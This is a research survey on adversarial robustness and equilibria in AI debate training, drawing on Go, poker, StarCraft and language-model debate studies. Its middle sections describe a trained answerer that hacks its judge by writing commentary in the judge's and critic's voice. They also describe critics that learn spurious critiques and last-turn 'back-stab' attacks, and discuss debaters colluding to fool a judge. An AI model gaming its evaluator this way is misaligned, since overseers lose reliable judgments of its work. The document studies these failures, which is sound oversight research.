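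In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The attacker started from random weights, partly to encourage unusual play, and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

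Training the first attacker took 20 processor-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

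A second attacker was trained against the repaired program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

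If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits is an average payoff of about 0.95. If the game is fair to both sides, KataGo at that setting was nearly as exploitable as a player can be.

Human amateurs beat this attacker, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the attacker beats KataGo. This cycle includes a superhuman player, which counts against the spinning top hypothesis. In a simplified model, Czarnecki and colleagues treat a game as a stack of layers, where every strategy beats everything in the layers below. Players who beat one another in a circle must share a layer, so this model would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs.

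Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the study's co-authors, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

These results show that an unfamiliar strategy could beat a very strong agent, but not that KataGo was at a local equilibrium. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker from random weights, far from KataGo's policy, so its success gives no information about nearby opponents. KataGo's policy also seems to have kept changing during training, because an attack that worked on an early version worked poorly on later ones.

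### Defences that did not hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network, even though the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

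Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's method with more training. The second alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether processing the board in small patches had caused the weakness. New or retrained attackers beat all three.

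| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Small-centred ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
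| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The fresh attacker in the fifth row needed less than 5% of the defender's compute. But it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring, which people find about equally easy to answer. The defenders learned to stop individual variants but not ring attacks in general.

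Three of the nine attackers did poorly against the defender they had trained on, but the attacker from the ninth round beat all of those defenders, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three unsuccessful attackers had become stuck in local minima. If so, their poor results were partly due to a weak search for attacks rather than to robust defenders.

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and suspect self-play. They suggest that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave a program "stuck in local equilibria". They did not test this, and Wu's experience supports a milder explanation. KataGo learned to stop the original attack once a tiny share of its games contained ring positions, so small steps in its weights could improve it. Self-play had failed to supply those positions. This resembles the critic that never sees the polished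 lie and recovers quickly once it does, rather than a critic that gets worse with every small change.

### Poker bots at the equilibrium of the wrong game

Earlier work on poker bots also showed that results between familiar opponents are a poor guide to worst-case performance. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a test called local best response. Here "local" means looking one action ahead, not making small changes in weights.

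The test player tracks the probability that its opponent holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and updates it after every bet using the opponent's strategy. It then chooses the action that would win the most chips on average if both players only checked or called from then on. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, and a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold half its hands. The test player would win 50% of the time against the hands that fold and 30% of the time against the hands that call. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Betting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips, so it bets.

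These are legal moves, so the test player can't win more on average than a perfect opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on how much the bot would lose to that opponent.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the second- and third-placed bots lost only 12 and 17 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested how exploitable these two bots and two older ones were. All four lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, over four times the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. The third-placed bot was the least exploitable, although the second-placed bot had beaten it head to head.

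These weaknesses came from simplifying the game, not from gradient training. The bots' designers grouped similar hands together, limited the bet sizes, and solved the smaller game with an algorithm that converges to an equilibrium. The recent bots were close to that equilibrium, but they lost because the full game contains distinctions that the smaller one leaves out. A debater whose network could not represent the difference between a sound argument and a polished lie could fail in the same way, and escaping a local optimum would not help it.

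The test can also miss a weakness, and its result depends on which bets the test player is allowed to make. One bot kept every card distinct but knew only four actions, which were to fold, call, bet the pot or bet all its chips. Limited to the same four actions, the test player lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact best response would have won 90. When the test player could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403.

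Agents with similar match results can differ in robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents which were closely matched in the card game Legends of Code and Magic scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The result comes from a single attack on each agent, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

### Why AlphaStar needed opponents that only attack

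StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a difficulty much like the valley in the toy games. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units does worse if it starts building aircraft but uses them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions that would make aircraft worth building.

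AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, started training from a network that imitated human games, and later versions were penalised for moving away from that network. In a simplified experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 149 without human data, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0. Self-play without human data failed to find good strategies in the time allowed, but this result doesn't show whether training had reached a true local optimum or a long plateau.

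Agents trained by plain self-play also forgot how to beat their earlier versions. They reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as agents trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but their lowest win rate against those earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), training against all past versions was not enough to produce strong agents either, because an agent that maximises its average win rate loses little by ignoring a strong but rare counter-strategy.

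The developers added exploiters, agents meant to expose weaknesses even if they were easy to beat. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. A main exploiter that beat all three main agents in over 70% of games joined the league as a permanent opponent, and its successor restarted from the human-imitating weights to look for another weakness.

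In the simplified experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The league's score on a measure of how hard it was to exploit rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Training without exploiters had therefore left weaknesses in the agents. But the exploiters started from the human-imitating network, not from the agents they attacked, so their success doesn't show that those agents were at a local equilibrium.

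AlphaStar's final ranking also does not show how exploitable it remained. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

### Exact measurements in smaller games

The strongest evidence for ordinary gradient training comes from games small enough that a best response can be computed exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses five such games. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are variants of tic-tac-toe and small-board Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest has about 29 billion states, and the exact calculation takes less than two minutes. The paper defines exploitability as the average payoff of a best-responding opponent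 who plays each side half the time, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The researchers compared three general-purpose policy-gradient methods with four algorithms designed for such games, including some that respond to a mixture of past opponents and one that grows a population of best responses. They tried 50 random settings of each algorithm per game, then reran the best five from ten new random starts, for over 7,000 runs in all. None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the general-purpose ones, and most did clearly worse. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking, unlike in the poker competition.

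The result depends on a strong entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found gradient methods weak because they set the bonus too low. The bonus works like the penalties discussed earlier, which can stop the players from circling. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches an equilibrium of such a penalised game. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

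Even in good runs, one of the general-purpose methods had an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one of the Hex games. At 0.20, a best response wins 60% of games if none are drawn. An exact solver that stores a separate strategy for every situation reduced both figures to 0.001 or less. But the networks had trained for only ten million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that longer training would reduce their exploitability. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence of a bad local equilibrium.

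Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar and that they tested only one version of each specialised method. For debate, the small size of the games is a more important limitation. A player on a nine-cell board has at most nine moves, so a bonus for randomness soon makes it try all of them. The same bonus would hardly ever lead a language model to a particular long argument.

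### What changes when the game is a debate

The rules of Go decide who won, but in debate a judge decides and can be wrong. An attacker can therefore win either with a lie that the critic fails to refute or by persuading the judge of a lie that the critic has refuted. A perfect critic protects only against the first. The passing trick against KataGo is the nearest equivalent in Go to judge hacking, because the attacker won through the details of the scoring. Wang and colleagues could fix it with one rule about when to pass, since the scoring was exact and they could see what had gone wrong. If an attacker wins a debate, a developer must first find out whether the critic or the judge failed, on a question that may be too hard for people to answer.

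Nobody can compute an exact best response to a language-model debater. The poker test also depends on a short list of hidden states, the 1,326 possible hands, and no such list exists of what a debater might know. The remaining method is the one used against KataGo, which is to train an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the three failed attackers in the Go experiments show how misleading a low bound can be.

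Language models start from human text, which gives debate one advantage over Go. KataGo learned from self-play and missed a pattern that amateurs easily learn to handle. But AlphaStar's training also started from human play and continued to use it, and its developers still needed exploiter agents to find its weaknesses.

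## What trained language-model debaters have settled on

A handful of studies have trained language models by debate. None then trained a new opponent against the finished debaters, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, so nobody knows how exploitable these debaters are. The studies show how debaters behave after training and, in one case, whether they had stopped improving.

Bad behaviour after training could have two causes. Training may have left the debaters at a local equilibrium, where a very different policy would win more often. Alternatively, the judge may err so regularly that exploiting its mistakes is the best policy. The payoff f includes those mistakes, so false arguments can win even at a global equilibrium of f. A wider search for strategies can move debaters out of a local equilibrium, but if the judge is flawed, the search may only find better ways to mislead.

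### Self-play on reading questions

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first gain in judge accuracy from this kind of training. Radhakrishnan had tried it in 2023 and found no significant gain. In the 2024 study, two copies of Llama 3 8B argue about a short story, one for the right answer to a question and one for the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts, sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote.

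The model writes pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate, and training makes it more likely to produce the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. Judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers found no such trend in consultancy, where one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

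The researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a false answer, and the experiment could not show whether training leads debaters to choose true ones. They measured skill by a tournament among versions of the model from the same training process. As the poker results showed, a model can win often against such opponents and still lose badly to an unfamiliar one. Arnesen and colleagues also saw signs that more training would raise accuracy further, which suggests the debaters had not yet settled.

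### A Gemini answerer with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind used much more capable models and let the answerer choose its own answer. The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges whether its final answer is correct. The policy starts slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 66.7% on held-out problems but soon overtakes it, so a weaker model supervises a stronger one for most of the training. The team used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

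| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Without a critic, the answerer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such passages, and by 60%, almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

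In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders are still possible after lunch. The correct count is 704, because the ninth letter can arrive at any point in the afternoon or the secretary may already have typed it. The answerer assumed that this letter arrives straight after lunch and gave 128. Its answer included remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the argument easily. The judge accepted the answer.

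With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed well correlated with the truth for much longer. The critic often pointed out steps that the answerer had skipped. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, but these complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

The gain in peak accuracy from debate is about 2 points, or 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one trained on true answers. The team pooled the four debate runs, which differed in word limits and prompts, because they behaved alike. The team estimates a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

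A second set of runs used a weaker judge, with its reasoning switched off and its verdicts limited to fewer than fifty words. The answerer hacked this judge sooner. A critic helped, and a rebuttal from the answerer also helped, bringing accuracy close to that of the standard judge with one critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge. The debates were poor, with the critic inventing quotations and the answerer replying in capital letters, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

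### Whether the Gemini debaters had stopped improving

A steady win rate can hide continuing change, so the team played each version of the answerer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, 5% of the run apart, and did the same for each critic. Later answerers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed answerer until about 25%. After that, the team saw no consistent progress or clear cycles.

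This is better evidence than a flat win rate. In the earlier example of many topics that each follow f = xy, a critic that is an angle θ further round the circle than the answerer earns, on average,

½ r² sin θ

per topic, where r is the radius of the circle. Later critics would therefore beat earlier answerers, and later answerers would beat earlier critics. If a lap took a fifth of the run, a gap of 5% would be a quarter of a lap, where the advantage is largest. The test would miss a cycle that took exactly a tenth of the run, because the gap would then be half a lap and sin θ would be zero. It would also be weak against very slow cycles.

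The test compares only neighbouring versions of one network, so it does not show how the answerer would perform against a critic with a different style of attack. The team also did not train a fresh critic against the final answerer. In a related experiment, it trained a critic by itself, using true labels and a fixed set of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts are too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn much from them. If so, the critic's reward in debate may have levelled off early more because of the judge than because the critic reached a local optimum.

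The run on true answers shows that the same starting model can reach 77.3%, so better answerers exist. That model could be tested against the final debate critic. If it won more often than the debate-trained answerer, debate training would have stopped short of a best response. If it did no better, the judge and the critic would be rewarding something other than correctness. However, a model trained only on final answers may lose because it explains itself badly. The team says it does not know why accuracy levels off below the run on true answers.

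The team also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable. Because the answerer and critic share one set of weights, the cut makes the steps smaller for both and leaves their relative speed unchanged. In the earlier quadratic game, smaller steps could turn an outward spiral into an inward one if the critic was already learning faster than the answerer. The cut also complicates the comparison with the runs that had no critic. Only half of each batch trained the answerer's solutions, and each step was smaller, so debate may have partly delayed hacking rather than prevented it. Delay is probably not the whole explanation, because the answerer's accuracy stopped improving well before the end of training, and by the end it still had not started to impersonate the judge.

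### Starting from a dishonest debater

The team also tested whether training would correct a debater that started out lying. It prompted the answerer to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. The answerer began ignoring its instructions about 20% of the way through the run, and by late in training it was indistinguishable from an answerer with the normal prompt.

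This looks like evidence that training escapes dishonest equilibria, but the test was easy. The weights were the same as in the other runs, and only the prompt made the model lie. The model could already solve many of the problems, so it could become honest through a small change, without first passing through behaviour that earned less reward. Some of the lies were also clumsy. In one, the model wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The team calls the test relatively mild and leaves misbehaviour learned in training to future work.

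Prompting the critic to mislead had a more lasting effect. With the weakened judge, the critic claimed nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted these claims. The judge's verdicts got worse, although the answerer's accuracy ended up about the same.

The post that accompanied *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* states a related assumption, that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already misaligned could instead collude to fool the judge. The team therefore starts with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and trains them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". This argument applies to models close to that starting point, and gives no reason to expect that training would break up collusion between models that had already learned it.

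### Word limits and the critic's advantage

When its critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate. The critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and the answerer's accuracy collapsed. The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, and left the critic's hidden reasoning unlimited. All three limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

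Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate, so it had little to gain from any change, however large. Its policy was therefore close to a best response to that answerer under that judge, and its success does not point to a local equilibrium. The remedy was to take away the winning strategy, because a search for stronger critics would have made the problem worse.

The 150-word limit prevents critics from refuting some lies, because the errors take longer than that to explain to a weak judge. Such a lie could survive at a global equilibrium of the restricted game, even if training found the best critic available.

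*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) also reports that critics trained by reinforcement learning mislead the judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions of a standard mathematics test, with either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen itself as the judge. A run of about 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost around $250.

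Accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training on the judge alone but worse than training on true answers. With Qwen as the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, and the judge was almost always right at the start. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic.

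Meanwhile, the judges rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In four-turn debates, the critic often began by agreeing that the answer looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the answerer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call the first strategy "spurious critique" and the second "back-stab".

It may seem odd that the answerer improved while the judge deteriorated. The answerer learns from the difference between what correct and incorrect answers earn, so it can still improve as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often. The following figures are invented to show this for an answerer that is right 70% of the time:

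| Critic | Correct answers accepted | False answers accepted | Judge is right | Extra reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 78% | 0.40 |
| Harsh about everything | 30% | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Always wins | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 |

In the second row, the judge is no more accurate than a coin flip, but the answerer still has a strong incentive to be correct. In the third row, the answerer has no such incentive, and any small differences in reward may be unrelated to correctness. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse in the Gemini runs without a word limit.

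These training runs were short and the judge's behaviour was still changing, so the runs had probably not converged. Wells and colleagues had not yet compared their trained critic with a fixed one and did not train a new opponent for either debater.

Still, the rules alone explain the dishonest critiques. A critic earns nothing for admitting that an answer is correct, but it earns more on average by making a false objection if the judge sometimes accepts one. With such a judge, a false critique is the best response to a correct answer, at a global optimum as well as a local one. The Gemini critic behaved this way even though its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

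Wells and colleagues make a similar distinction. Prompts and initial weights affect which equilibrium training reaches, while the order of turns and the judge's criteria determine which equilibria exist. They attribute spurious critiques to the second kind of design choice and expect them to occur with other models and tasks. They suggest penalising the critic when the answerer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these fixes would last or whether subtler failures would replace spurious critiques.

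The Google DeepMind team is less worried about dishonest critics. After training, it keeps only the answerer's first turn and discards the critic, which it compares to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. It accepts a lying critic if the answerer still learns to be correct. This position depends on the gap in the table's last column persisting under more training than anyone has tried, and on tasks with no answer key to show whether it has closed.

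### Judges that stop checking

Two studies that involved no training help explain why critics find judges easy to exploit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. A critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to check. In the two pairs where the critic had no measurable effect, the judge checked the answer itself far less often after hearing from the critic, and took the critic's disagreement as evidence in its own right.

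Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people and weaker models debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

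Neither study trained its debaters to exploit the judge. Some judges did no better, or did worse, after debates that used ordinary arguments, and training would give debaters an incentive to find the judges' weak points. In any experiment that uses a small model as judge, including most of those above, the debaters may therefore have reached a true optimum under a flawed judge.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

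Debate training assumes that a critic that learns alongside the answerer is better than a fixed one. The Google DeepMind team found some support for this in preliminary runs, where debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) suggests the opposite.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without updating any weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. An optimised answerer draws several solutions and uses the one the judge scores highest after the critic has replied. An optimised critic draws several critiques and uses the one that lowers the judge's score most. The main experiment covered 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions and cost about $500 per question in calls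 to the debater.

On the programming questions, choosing solutions to please the judge raised the win rate but lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this. Optimising the critic or the rebuttal as well made almost no difference to accuracy. The rebuttal itself helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs.

The effect varied between questions. On five of ten programming questions, a critic that chose the best of ten critiques raised accuracy, because the better critiques worked out a specific input on which a wrong program failed. On another question, none of the critiques contained a working counterexample, so selection favoured objections that sounded convincing, and accuracy fell. A stronger critic therefore helps when it can find a refutation, but can lower accuracy when it cannot.

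A follow-up analysis of the same data found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores across them. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions that also had a rebuttal. This suggests the critic was mainly reducing noise in the judge's verdicts, which doesn't require adversarial training.

We can learn little about local equilibria from these results. The method compares all the sampled arguments, so no valley can stop it from finding the best one in the sample. But it can choose only among arguments the model already produces fairly often. Picking the best of ten makes any given argument at most ten times as likely, so one the model produces once in a million attempts would still appear at most once in 100,000. Wells and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can go further, because gradual changes to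 the weights can produce behaviour that was extremely unlikely at the start.

That difference may reconcile the two findings. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form one fixed source of reward, which the answerer can learn to exploit with enough training. Ten or twenty samples may be too few for that. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic might start to matter only once the answerer has learned to beat the untrained one. But the DeepMind team describes its frozen-critic runs only briefly, so neither result settles the matter.

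### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate and concluded that it fails in practice. According to the abstract, the models converge to degenerate strategies, which exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria. The paper's data do not support that description.

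Guan and Hou gave the prover and the estimator separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated questions about long passages, and more capable models supplied the verdicts on the final subclaims. The estimator trained every step to make its probabilities match those verdicts. The prover trained by reinforcement learning every fifth step, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version. The main run had at most 100 steps, so the prover received no more than 20 updates.

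This schedule follows the theorists' advice to update the estimator more often. But the estimator was rewarded for accuracy, so the game was no longer zero-sum, and its equilibria may differ from the theorem's.

The prover hardly changed during training. The divergence between its policy and the starting version stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near one half, even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou write that the prover behaves like a static policy that sometimes wins by chance, and that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

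The prover here never left its starting point, and its rewards were too noisy to show which direction would have helped. A flat plateau, too strong a penalty, or too few updates could also produce this pattern. In a bad local equilibrium, the debaters would instead have changed their behaviour and then stopped changing it.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, though the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates, limited hardware and no test of obfuscated arguments. Training the 8-billion-weight model for 120 steps took four days, and the results were no clearer. They propose making the verdicts on the final subclaims reliable, training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and only then training both models together. Until such a run produces a prover that beats its own starting version, the experiment is evidence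 only of how hard it is to get training started, not of which equilibria training would reach.

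## Ways to test for a poor equilibrium and to leave it

Methods for finding a poor equilibrium or training past it differ mainly in how far they search from the debaters' current strategies. Fresh opponents, populations of opponents and regret minimisation can all find a lie far from those strategies, provided that some part of the training can produce it. Adjusting the learning speeds or regularising the game mostly helps the debaters settle at a nearby equilibrium. Changing the rules of the debate can remove a bad equilibrium altogether.

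### Fresh opponents against a frozen debater

A developer can test a critic by freezing its weights and training new answerers solely to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The new answerers should start from different models, such as the current answerer, the pretrained model behind it and a model fine-tuned to lie.

In the first toy game, where x is the critic's suspicion and y runs from honesty at 0 to the polished lie at 2, whether a new answerer finds the lie depends on where it starts. Training leaves both weights at 0. A new answerer that starts at y = 0 has zero gradient and stays honest. One that starts at a random point between −1 and 2 reaches the polished lie only if it starts above 1.26, which happens about 25% of the time. The chance that every start misses the lie is 24% with five random starts and 4% with eleven.

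A random start is much less likely to succeed in a larger space. If the lie required five separate skills, each behind a valley like this one, about one random start in 1,100 would succeed.

A failed search gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If 60 random starts all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such starts would succeed. This estimate does not cover lies that such starts cannot reach.

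A successful attacker is stronger evidence, but its payoff does not directly give the critic's exploitability, because nobody knows the value of a real debate game. The developer can instead estimate the sum of the two debaters' exploitabilities, called the duality gap, by also freezing the answerer, training fresh critics against it and adding the two gains.

If the attacker won with a false answer, the developer can resume training the critic against that attacker to find out why the critic lost. If the critic soon starts winning, it lost because it had not been trained against that answer. If it keeps losing, the developer can train critics from other starting points to test whether any of them can learn to refute it.

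Anil and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their prover-verifier games, where a persuader argues that the answer is yes and a checker decides. A checker can do well in training by spotting an accidental feature of the persuader's false messages, and a critic that catches only clumsy lies has the same weakness. They therefore did not rely on the checker's training accuracy. They froze the checker and attacked it in two ways, by training the persuader further and by optimising each message directly with a numerical method.

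In one task, the checker had to find the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image. It could see only part of the image, and the persuader told it where to look. A checker trained against an adversarial persuader accepted no false claims from the further-trained persuader and almost none from the optimised messages. A checker trained with a cooperative persuader accepted every false claim. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-find false proofs may remain.

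Optimising messages avoids local minima in weight space, because the attack changes the argument and not the network. But the messages tested were lists of real numbers, which can be optimised with gradients. Text is discrete, so an attacker on a language-model critic would have to search over wordings by trial and error.

Another test takes less compute and needs no new attacker. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained the same pair of agents several times from different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. In a game of laser tag, the pairs' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest, because the agents had overfitted to their own partners. In two other games, where coordination mattered less, the score fell by 2% or less.

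Debate is zero-sum, so the debaters' combined score stays the same whether or not they are in a poor equilibrium. A developer could instead check whether critics do worse against answerers from other training runs than against the answerers they trained with. Passing this test is weak evidence of a good equilibrium, because runs that start from the same pretrained model may share a blind spot, as the three Go programs that lost to the same attack did.

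### Populations of opponents

A population method keeps old opponents in training, so that a critic cannot forget how to refute them. Lanctot and colleagues propose a general version called policy-space response oracles:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play every critic against every answerer and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies for each player.
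4. Train a new critic against the mixture of answerers, and a new answerer against the mixture of critics.
5. Add both to the population and go back to step 2.

Different choices of mixture in step 3 give several older methods. The method is double oracle if each mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the table, and fictitious play if each mixture gives every past policy equal weight. If each mixture contains only the newest policy, each player learns to beat only its latest opponent.

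The toy game shows double oracle at work. Suppose that step 4 always finds an exact best response. The first new answerer tells the polished lie. The critics then join one at a time:

| Newest critic | Mixture of critics | Most that the mixture concedes |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Always 0 | 0.5 |
| x = 1 | 0 in three-quarters of debates, 1 in the rest | 0.25 |
| x = 0.5 | 0 in half of debates, 0.5 in the rest | 0.125 |
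| x = 0.25 | Always 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The last row is the critic's best worst case, and no further best response improves on it.

If the new answerer instead learns by gradient steps from y = 0, it stays at y = 0. Nothing new enters the population, so the procedure stops in the first round with the critic still at x = 0. A population preserves lies and balances them against each other, but only after the search in step 4 has found them.

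The method can be slow even with exact best responses. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, but Lanctot and colleagues note that it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. With K policies per player, the payoff table has K² entries, but training takes most of the compute. Ten rounds require 20 complete reinforcement-learning runs, one for each new debater.

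To save time, Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once against slightly outdated copies of the others. In laser tag, this cut the loss from changing partners to between 5% and 15%. They also forced the mixtures to keep some weight on every past policy. In a small poker game, exploitability was lowest when 40% of play was drawn evenly from all policies. In the toy debate, a critic that meets the polished lie in a share q of its training debates settles at x = q. Setting q to a quarter would give the best worst-case result, but a developer would not know this in advance.

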